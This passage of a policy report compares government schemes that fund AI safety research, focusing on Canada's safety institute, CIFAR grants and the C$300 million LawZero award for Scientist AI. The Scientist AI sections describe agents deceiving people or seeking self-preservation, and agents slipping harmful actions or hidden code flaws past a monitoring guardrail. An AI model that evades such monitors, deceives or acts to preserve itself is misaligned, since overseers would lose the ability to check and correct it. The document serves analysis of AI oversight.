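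Published criticism of these choices seems to be scarce, but each invites an obvious objection.

People who worry most about extreme risks can point out that CIFAR took its first priorities from the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, which also covers loss of control over AI. At the institute's launch, Bengio called for "robust safety guarantees" for the most advanced models. Such research may take many years, so starting only once the danger is obvious could be too late. Many other bodies already study misinformation and discrimination.

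The directors argue, partly on practical grounds, that researchers can measure today's harms and check whether a remedy works, and that the public can see why the money matters. Régis argued that people will not adopt AI unless they think it is safe. The spillover argument also supports some of this work. For example, a tool that helps people who can't afford a lawyer detect fake evidence has few paying customers, so companies have little reason to build one.

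In practice, CIFAR moved towards the critics' position. By October 2025 it listed alignment among Canadian CAISI's priorities. By a rough count, eight of the programme's 24 projects are mainly about alignment or the control of AI agents, including all four in the Alignment Project. That is a large share for a programme that had said it would leave existential risk until later, although most of these projects would also be useful for ordinary AI systems.

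CIFAR's idea of safety can also be criticised for leaving out too much. Lisa Soder, a policy researcher whom Lowey quotes, warned before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that AI's "societal and environmental dangers" might be sidelined. She was writing about the summit, but CIFAR's rule on environmental research is an example of what she feared. The rule is defensible because C$27 million is a small sum, and energy researchers can study data centres without a safety institute. But it means that a town worried about a data centre's water use will get no help from Canada's main public programme on AI's risks.

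CIFAR is funding Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia and her partners, including members of First Nations, to develop a way for Indigenous communities to oversee how others use AI on their land and with their information. The group believes that safety frameworks often overlook Indigenous rights and control over data.

### The 2026 strategy and the British partnership

The federal government had intended the institute to work alongside a new law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died in January 2025 when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, suspended Parliament. The current AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the government did not plan to bring it back. Canadian CAISI has no regulatory powers, so if its researchers find that a model is dangerous, they can publish the result and advise ministers, but they can't make a company fix it.

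Solomon has pushed hard for businesses to adopt AI, and the government now usually presents safety as a way to build the trust that adoption requires. The national AI strategy of June 2026 nonetheless promised the institute C$50 million. The Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences, in *Federation's response to Canada's new National AI Strategy*, says the money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported that the strategy also contained C$130 million to commercialise AI research.

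The C$50 million is probably new money on top of the institute's original C$50 million, because the government described it as expanding the institute. It is unclear how much of it will go to CIFAR. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomes the plan to increase the number of AI Chairs to nearly 200 and mentions the safety programme with pride, but it does not mention new funding for the programme. An emphasis on testing models would suit the NRC better than CIFAR, a charity that gives grants to professors.

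The institute also signed a memorandum with its South Korean counterpart in July 2026, and on 13 October Canada and Britain renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards and hold regular exchanges about what the most advanced models can do. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

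The governments promise only to "explore" exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations, and they announced no money or new research grants. The 2025 agreement on the Alignment Project was much narrower, but it funded four research projects that outsiders can identify and follow. The new partnership mostly involves officials sharing information, and much of what it achieves will probably stay secret.

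## Canada and Germany's joint funding of LawZero

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. The commitment was much larger than the one Canada made four weeks later, when it renewed its partnership with Britain. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate what is true without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to check what AI agents are about to do and block dangerous actions. The governments have published very little about what they expect in return.

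### The money

Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, reports that Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. The total is C$300 million if a euro is worth C$1.50.

LawZero (2026) called the award a commitment of "up to" that amount, so LawZero may receive less. Neither government seems to have published the conditions for paying the full sum or the number of years it covers. Canadian federal rules distinguish grants, which recipients can usually spend without a detailed account, from contributions, which come with conditions and audits. The words "up to" suggest that the award is a contribution, since officials often set a maximum for contributions and then pay for eligible costs, but this is a guess.

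In June 2025, Bengio said that US$30 million would fund LawZero for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At that rate, about C$27 million a year, C$300 million would last about 11 years. LawZero will probably spend the money much faster, because it had 15 employees then, had about 30 by February 2026, and planned to have more than 100.

LawZero alone may receive six times the Alignment Project's £27 million for 60 projects. That £27 million is about C$49 million at the rate of C$1.80 to the pound that the Government of Canada (2025) used for that fund. The award is also about six times what LawZero had raised from donors, which The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* put at more than US$35 million.

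LawZero plans to spend the new money on researchers, computing and an office in Berlin. Two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, will help it set up dedicated "sovereign" computing in Canada, according to Riehl (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Governments use "sovereign" to describe computers on their own territory and under their own laws. Fortin (2026) writes in *ALL IN 2026* that only part of LawZero's computing will be in Canada, but does not say where the rest will be.

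### A predictor without goals

Companies usually make AI agents by training a language model to imitate human writing and then rewarding it for completing tasks. LawZero blames these methods for models that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. It wants to build an AI system that only answers questions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes the design of Scientist AI, which has two main parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the observed data, and an inference system uses those theories to calculate the probability of each possible answer to a question.

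Scientist AI's theories are supposed to be about the world rather than about what people write. If thousands of web pages praise a useless cure for back pain, a language model may learn to repeat the praise. Scientist AI should instead try to explain why the pages exist. The cure might work, or the people who wrote the pages might be selling it. If clinical trials found no benefit, the second theory explains the evidence better.

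*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes LawZero's long-term plan to train both parts from scratch to approximate Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner gives each theory a starting probability, then raises it if the theory predicted new evidence better than its competitors did. No computer can list every possible theory, so LawZero may use generative flow networks, the method in Bengio's CIFAR project, to sample the plausible ones.

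Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs several things to be an agent, and that removing any one of them prevents it from being one. For extra safety, they restrict two. Scientist AI would have no lasting goals and could only calculate probabilities. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* adds that it would have no memory.

### Checking a proposed action

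As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is above a set limit. It could do this for any agent, regardless of how the agent was built.

Suppose an agent looks after a hospital's computers and proposes to install a software update. The guardrail considers three theories about the update. Before it approves the action, it learns that the software company's website does not list the update. All the numbers are invented:

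| Theory | Probability at first | Chance of no listing if the theory is true | Probability afterwards | Chance of harm if installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update is genuine and works | 97% | 5% | 82% | 0% |
| It is genuine but stops some drug pumps | 2% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| It is fake and contains malware | 1% | 95% | 16% | 100% |

To get the new probabilities, the guardrail multiplies each theory's first probability by the chance of no listing, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. It then works out the overall risk:

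probability of harm = the sum, over all theories, of (probability of the theory × chance of harm if it is true)

The missing listing raises the risk from 2% to 17%. If the hospital's limit is 5%, the guardrail would have allowed the update before but now blocks it, even though malware is still not the most likely explanation.

Setting the limit is hard when an agent acts often. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 63%. A lower limit reduces this risk but blocks more harmless work. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. The hospital can probably agree that stopping a drug pump is harmful, but it may be much harder to agree on whether an agent's advice to a patient was manipulative.

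The estimates could also be wrong. A neural network would only approximate the Bayesian calculation, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes the difficulty of proving anything about the safety of such networks. An agent, or a person controlling one, might search for harmful actions that the guardrail rates as safe. DARPA's GARD programme studied this problem in image classifiers, where it also remains unsolved.

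Removing goals from the predictor also doesn't keep people from adding them. Someone could write software that asks it which of 10,000 possible actions would make the most money and then carries out the best one. The predictor and the software would together behave like an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Scientist AI could become more like an agent, because someone modifies it or by accident, and discuss ways to reduce the risk.

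On 2 July 2026, eleven weeks before the award, LawZero released a paper with a mathematical framework and a formal safety case for Scientist AI. It announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Critics can now challenge the paper's assumptions, but as with the TaxiNet proof, a correct argument about an idealised system may not apply to the system engineers build. A convincing test would put a working guardrail in front of capable agents and let outsiders try to get harmful actions past it.

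### How the governments chose LawZero

The award came out of talks between ministers about technology and trade. In December 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, agreed to form a digital alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) says the alliance's first product would be a declaration to encourage the commercialisation and adoption of AI.

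The ministers signed that declaration in Munich on 14 February 2026. It identified LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Later that month, Solomon said Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. LawZero could not yet say how much money it was asking for.

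The ministers announced the sum seven months later at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) describes a heated argument that week, in which the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for action on AI's risks and President Trump opposed it. The timing helped the announcement get attention, but Canada had committed in principle long before.

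The governments seem to have issued no call for proposals and published no review by outside experts, though officials may have consulted some privately. Without a competition, nobody outside government can tell whether the ministers compared LawZero with other groups or just liked the idea of supporting a famous Canadian scientist. House lawmakers made a similar complaint about NIST's plans to give RAND a far smaller sum.

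The governments also don't seem to have published any deliverables or milestones. LawZero could spend the money on hiring researchers, renting computers and opening an office without showing that Scientist AI works. DARPA gave the GARD teams numerical targets before they started. A comparable target for LawZero might be to block 99% of the harmful actions in an independent team's tests while blocking fewer than 1% of the harmless ones.

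It is just as unclear who will check LawZero's progress for the governments. LawZero has a board of directors and a Global Advisory Council, which it says will oversee its strategy and keep it to its mission. The council's first member was Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. The board includes Bengio; John Rose, who used to run Rolls-Royce; and Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded and where LawZero began. These people may supervise LawZero well, but several are close to it, and a board's duty is to its organisation rather than to Canadian and German taxpayers.

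### One large bet or many small ones

The best argument for giving so much to one group is that its idea may be impossible to test cheaply. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power in one place, and a few hundred researchers with C$800,000 each could not do it separately. A single team can also keep the same engineers for years, whereas academics on short grants have to keep applying for more funding.

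If ten groups with different ideas get C$30 million each, and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. A single C$300 million project would need better odds than that to be the better choice. But if C$30 million is too little to test any of the ideas properly, each group's chance might be only 0.5%. The chance of at least one success would then be about 5%, and a single project with a 10% chance would be twice as likely to succeed. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much money a fair test of Scientist AI needs, and LawZero has not published an estimate.

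Some evidence supports spreading money out. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie of the University of Ottawa found that Canadian researchers with larger federal grants had less scientific impact per dollar. They recommended funding more researchers rather than concentrating money on a few. However, their study covered ordinary academic research, most of which doesn't require training a large AI model.

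Bengio's other main argument is that companies have less reason to develop an AI that only answers questions, because they make money from agents that do people's work. LawZero says its non-profit structure keeps it "insulated from market and government pressures". This is believable for market pressures but harder to maintain now for government ones, because if the full C$300 million arrives, the two governments will have supplied more than 85% of all the money LawZero has raised. Solomon presented the award as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different aim from making AI safe everywhere. A future government could decide that it wanted a commercial product instead.

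Public criticism of the award by named experts is hard to find, but the approach has drawn well-known objections. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only give information will lose out to agents, because agents are more useful and can learn better by choosing their own actions. If he is right, Scientist AI won't replace agents, and its value for safety will depend mostly on how well it can supervise them.

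LawZero's AI has to understand what agents are doing to supervise them, but the companies that build those agents have far more computing power. If LawZero spent half of its C$300 million on computing over five years, at C$4 an hour for each AI chip (an illustrative price), it could keep about 850 chips running, while leading companies use hundreds of thousands. Progress in general-purpose models seems to have led Britain's ARIA to drop its own plan to fund a single machine-learning organisation.

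Supporters can answer that checking an action is often easier than thinking of it. A simple guardrail could detect that an agent is sending money to an unknown account. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* argues for an honest AI that monitors more persuasive ones. The supporters' answer is weaker for the most worrying actions. A guardrail that is worse at biology than the agent may not detect a step towards a dangerous virus, and one that is worse at programming may miss a flaw the agent has hidden in its code.

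Even if LawZero's guardrail works, AI companies may not adopt it. They already have their own monitors and may not want an outside system that slows their agents down. LawZero cannot require them to use it, and neither Canada nor Germany has announced a plan to do so.

Bengio also has other uses in mind for Scientist AI. LawZero (2025) says a system that proposes and weighs hypotheses could help with scientific research and drug discovery. The Gates Foundation gave LawZero money in August 2025 to work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, which other researchers might find useful even if Scientist AI fails.

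The governments could limit their risk by paying in stages. They might, for example, give LawZero C$50 million to build a medium-sized guardrail, have an independent team attack it, and release the rest only if the guardrail outperformed the monitors that companies already use. They may have agreed to something like this, since the award's "up to" wording allows it. If so, publishing the terms would answer much of the case against the award. Otherwise, they could find it politically awkward to stop funding a project that two ministers announced on stage.

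## How the cases compare on membership, output and independence

The LawZero award, worth up to C$300 million, is the largest of the AI cases with a public total and has the fewest published conditions. Most of the smaller schemes that paid researchers have produced tools or papers, while the unpaid consortia have little public output. No case is strong on all three kinds of independence.

| Case | Form | Who pays | Sum | Size |
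|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH, from 1987 | Consortium | Members and, until 1996, the Pentagon | About $200 million a year | 14 founding members |
| Assured Autonomy, 2018–2022 | Managed programme | DARPA | No public total | Teams for three kinds of vehicle |
| GARD, about 2020–2024 | Managed programme | DARPA | No public total; $10 million requested for 2024 | 13 to 15 organisations |
| ELSA, from 2022 | Consortium with a research grant | EU, Britain and Switzerland | About €10 million | 26 members at first, later over 40 |
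| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from 2023 | Pooled fund | NSF and Open Philanthropy | $20 million planned | 11 projects in the first round, at least 2 in the second |
| NIST's consortium (AISIC), from 2024 | Consortium | Members, mostly in staff time | Fee of $1,000 a year; no grants | Over 290 members in March 2026 |
| South Korea's consortium, from 2024 | Consortium | Members, apparently in kind | No public budget | 24 signatories |
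| Canadian CAISI, from 2024 | Grants through CIFAR, plus government projects | Canadian government | C$50 million over five years | 24 CIFAR projects, 13 at the NRC |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | Pooled fund | Governments, companies, charities and investors | £27 million | 60 projects |
| LawZero award, 2026 | Single award | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | One organisation |

The arrangements for choosing and checking the work vary just as much:

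| Case | Who selects the work | What it must deliver | Who tests the results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Members, with DARPA overseeing | Methods for making ever smaller chip features | Members; GAO reviewed progress | Subsidy ended in 1996; went international in 1999 |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA's manager | Tools and vehicle demonstrations | The teams, on vehicles from separate contractors | Finished; tools public |
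| GARD | DARPA's manager | Defences that meet numerical targets, and a testbed | A separate team and a government evaluator; scores unpublished | Finished; tools public |
| ELSA | Members proposed the agenda | Research, benchmarks and small grants | No published outside test | EU funding ran to August 2026 |
| NSF scheme | NSF, advised by outside experts | Annual and final reports, and a public summary | Each team, under its own plan | Projects running; no third round |
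| NIST's consortium | NIST | Nothing fixed for each member | No published outside test | Relaunched in May 2026 |
| South Korea's consortium | Institute and members, with government guidance | Nothing binding | No published outside test | Little visible activity |
| Canadian CAISI | Academics and experts at CIFAR; officials at the NRC | Varies by project; unpublished for the NRC | No published outside test | Running, with more money promised |
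| Alignment Project | UK AISI and partners, advised by a panel | Outputs agreed for each project, and a final report | UK AISI's staff | Projects running; second round never opened |
| LawZero award | Ministers | Unpublished | Unpublished | Announced in September |

### What members gave up

SEMATECH asked the most of its members, who owed at least $1 million a year and lent it some of their best engineers. NIST asks for $1,000 and whatever staff time a member chooses to give. Since 2026 it has also limited what members may say publicly about the consortium. South Korea's members signed a memorandum that probably isn't binding. Researchers who win grants or DARPA contracts get paid, but they give up some control. GARD's teams worked towards DARPA's targets, and an Alignment Project team under the DSIT contract needs the department's agreement to change its plans.

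High dues discourage casual members, but they also kept small chip makers out of SEMATECH. The first member list from NIST (2024) includes Bank of America, Apple and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. A union institute would have been unlikely to pay SEMATECH's dues, and its advice probably improves guidance on how employers use AI.

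The competitive schemes have produced more research than the open consortia, but they paid for it, so it's hard to tell whether careful selection or money made the difference. SEMATECH and ELSA suggest that money matters more, since both were consortia that produced a lot once they had a budget for joint work. A consortium that admitted almost anyone and paid every member would be a better test, but no government covered here has tried that.

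### Tools, papers, standards and changed behaviour

Tools are the best-documented output. GARD produced its Armory testbed and a dataset of physical attacks, Assured Autonomy produced verification software such as NNV, and ELSA built a platform for benchmarks. SEMATECH helped suppliers improve machines that its members then bought. CIFAR's teams are still building their tools. The closest the NIST consortium came to a tool is a reporting template, but NIST never announced a finished version.

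A safety institute can also produce useful tools without a partnership. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, UK AISI's in-house software for testing models.

Over 220 papers acknowledge ELSA, and at least two acknowledge the Alignment Project, which is three years younger. Assured Autonomy's researchers published detailed tests of the TaxiNet aircraft system. NSF's and CIFAR's researchers have presumably published too, but neither funder seems to have compiled a list. Paper counts favour older programmes and researchers with several grants, so a more informative measure is whether a paper reported results its backers might not have wanted. Both the TaxiNet tests and the Alignment Project's study of midtraining produced such results.

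Only NIST's consortium has draft standards among its tasks, and there is no finished standard that members mainly wrote.

Changes in developers' practices are the hardest output to find. The clearest example is the retraining of TaxiNet, which was only a prototype. For SEMATECH, the evidence is Intel's estimate of its own savings and testimony from suppliers. For large AI models, nobody seems to have published a case of a company changing its training or delaying a release because of work by one of these consortia or grant-holders. Direct testing by the institutes has a better record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, though their source is the government's own annual report.

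SEMATECH is also the only case with substantial outside evaluation. Congress's auditors reviewed it while it was running, and economists later argued over its effect on research spending. No similar evaluation of the AI cases is public. It is still early to evaluate the Alignment Project and CIFAR, but GARD finished two years ago and had a separate team measuring its results, so DARPA could publish those measurements.

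### Three kinds of independence

| Case | Freedom from funders in choosing projects | Freedom from political direction | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Strong: members led | Fairly strong: Congress limited the Pentagon's control | Limited by trade secrets |
| DARPA's two programmes | Weak: DARPA set the goals | Weak: tied to defence priorities | Mostly strong |
| ELSA | Fairly strong: members wrote the agenda | Fairly strong | Strong |
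| NSF scheme | Strong on winners, weaker on the topic | Exposed to the cuts that began in 2025 | Strong |
| NIST's consortium | No grants from companies, but they are most of the members | Weak: its aims changed with the president | Weak for public statements, unclear for papers |
| South Korea's consortium | Unclear | Weak: the government gives policy guidance | Unclear |
| CIFAR's grants | Strong as regards companies | Fairly strong: no minister has to approve winners | No known limits |
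| NRC's projects | Weak: officials choose | Weak | Weak: most projects have no public name |
| Alignment Project | Unclear: each funder could score bids | Moderate: DSIT can change or stop projects it funds | Mostly strong, but terms vary |
| LawZero award | Strong as regards companies | Exposed to two governments | Terms unpublished |

These ratings are rough, and they describe institutions without accounting for individuals' own ties. In House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, science committee chair Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a "clear conflict of interest". ARIA and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project. The letter doesn't mention the project, and there is no sign that Clifford influenced its grants. But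 such concerns are hard to dismiss because UK AISI has not published each partner's role in the grant decisions.

### Does company money change conclusions?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often, so if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-sponsored ones would. They also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

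Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Its standard checks for bias did not explain the gap, and sponsored studies did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). A company can still get a favourable answer from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak treatment.

Evidence on mixed funding is more relevant to a scheme like the Alignment Project. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding and reports that results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. Other funders may have a moderating influence, or companies may prefer to share the cost of trials they are less sure about.

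*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between the funder and the conclusion in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. But 32 of 40 industry trials (80%) were positive, compared with 7 of 11 trials with other declared funders (64%). Industry trials were thus positive 1.26 times as often, which is close to Cochrane's estimates, and 11 trials are too few to distinguish this gap from chance.

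The difference is much larger in nutrition research. According to *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*, 55.6% of articles with food industry involvement had findings favourable to the industry, compared with 9.7% of a random sample without it. Many articles in the random sample may not have concerned a product, so some of the difference probably comes from the choice of subject.

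None of these ratios applies directly to alignment research. A drug trial often finds that one treatment works better than another, and the sponsor usually sells one of them. A theorem about incentives for AI agents doesn't compare products in this way. The medical evidence is more relevant when researchers test a backer's model or compare a backer's safety method with a rival's.

### Does it change topics?

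Influence over topics is a more general problem, because every funder has to decide what to pay for. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 articles in leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, employment or collaboration. These ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. That pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not show that industry money caused it.

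In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 1,178 AI safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while only the universities still published research on bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems with models in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice.

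Companies already do much alignment research, but this is a weaker argument against public spending than it seems. Strauss and colleagues count all the later training that makes a model follow instructions as alignment, and companies would pay for that anyway. The finding has little bearing on theory far from practical use or on methods for detecting deception. It does support schemes that study AI in use, such as Britain's Systemic Safety Grants and CIFAR's tool for detecting fake evidence in court. A government that wants more of this research probably has to ask for it, since only 6% of university papers dealt with the same high-stakes problems.

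Excluding companies from a fund doesn't remove their influence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that most academic computer scientists have at some point been funded or employed by a big technology company, and public funders choose their reviewers from this same group. In social media research, 34% of the academic editors had industry ties, compared with 21% of authors. Declarations of interest may not reveal these ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties for 42% of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests. A funder that relies on reviewers to declare conflicts should therefore check some of the declarations.

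### Governments as funders

Public funders can interfere too. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues surveyed researchers who had run trials on subjects such as diet, exercise and smoking. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 18% said a funder had tried to suppress or alter their findings. The figure was 28% for trials funded by ordinary government bodies, such as health departments, and 19% for those funded by dedicated research agencies, but the survey had only 104 respondents, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The paper also cites a 2015 survey in which 24% of Canadian federal scientists said someone had asked them to leave findings out of reports.

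In *How governments influence public health research*, Senior, Teimouri and colleagues (2025) found 17 documents on the subject, 13 of which described mainly negative influence. They were looking for accounts of influence, so their review can't show how often governments influence research.

The findings about governments probably apply to AI safety better than those about drug trials do. A health department that runs an anti-smoking campaign has a stake in whether the campaign works. Similarly, NIST now has the job of promoting American AI, and ministers in Britain and Canada want businesses to adopt the technology. NSF, UKRI and CIFAR have less at stake in any single result, which is a reason to let bodies like them choose and supervise the projects.

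### Dependence on company goodwill

AI companies have a source of influence that drug companies mostly lack. They generate and control the data that researchers need, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out, and they also provide much of the funding. A university can usually study a drug that is on sale without the maker's approval, but nobody can test an unreleased AI model without its developer's help.

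*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) said that close ties with companies gave the British and American institutes early access to models. It also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, and of governments using voluntary cooperation as a reason not to regulate.

Two years later, the British institute still had no legal right to access a model. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted that voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that they will act when the government's safety assessment differs from theirs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top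 research group* (2026). But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says the institute's published evaluations and free software provide more transparency than any other voluntary regime.

These are mostly judgements about legal powers, not evidence that an institute has softened a finding to stay on good terms with a company. The best evidence that access is fragile is an episode from September 2026, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount from press reports. The White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and UK AISI regained access after 17 days. The pressure came from another government, so an institute can lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings.

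Private evaluators have the same weakness. Companies either invite them in or pay them, and control the terms either way, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Among grant-holders, theorists are the least exposed to company control because they can prove theorems without access to anyone's model. Researchers who study how the most advanced models behave are the most exposed, even if all their funding is public.

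### What happened when money or governments changed

SEMATECH is the only case that clearly continued after its government funding ended. It could do so because most members kept paying. DARPA's programmes had planned end dates, and their public code let others continue the work. For example, a new version of NNV came out in 2026, about four years after Assured Autonomy was due to finish. GARD changed managers shortly before its research began, with no visible harm.

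Changes of government have altered what institutes work on more often than they have closed them. NIST's consortium survived the repeal of the order behind it, but lost its safety aims and was quiet for 16 months. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a shift from safety towards security at both the British and American institutes. Canada's institute lost the AI law it was supposed to work alongside, but the next government promised it another C$50 million. International work has held up less well. By April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* judged that America's withdrawal from joint testing had made the institute network's role in coordination increasingly nominal.

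Grant schemes have mostly kept their existing projects but not held another round. NSF stopped after two rounds, the Alignment Project's second round never opened, and ELSA's members were applying for new funding months before their grant ended. UK AISI has been giving grants since 2024, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it should avoid becoming a research funder, to protect its technical staff's time. If ministers agree, they could leave future rounds to UKRI, but UKRI's staff would still need specialists to judge the proposals.

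LawZero has not yet faced a change of this kind. Backing from two governments gives it some protection, since Canada's C$150 million could continue if Germany withdrew, unless the unpublished terms make each country's share depend on the other's.
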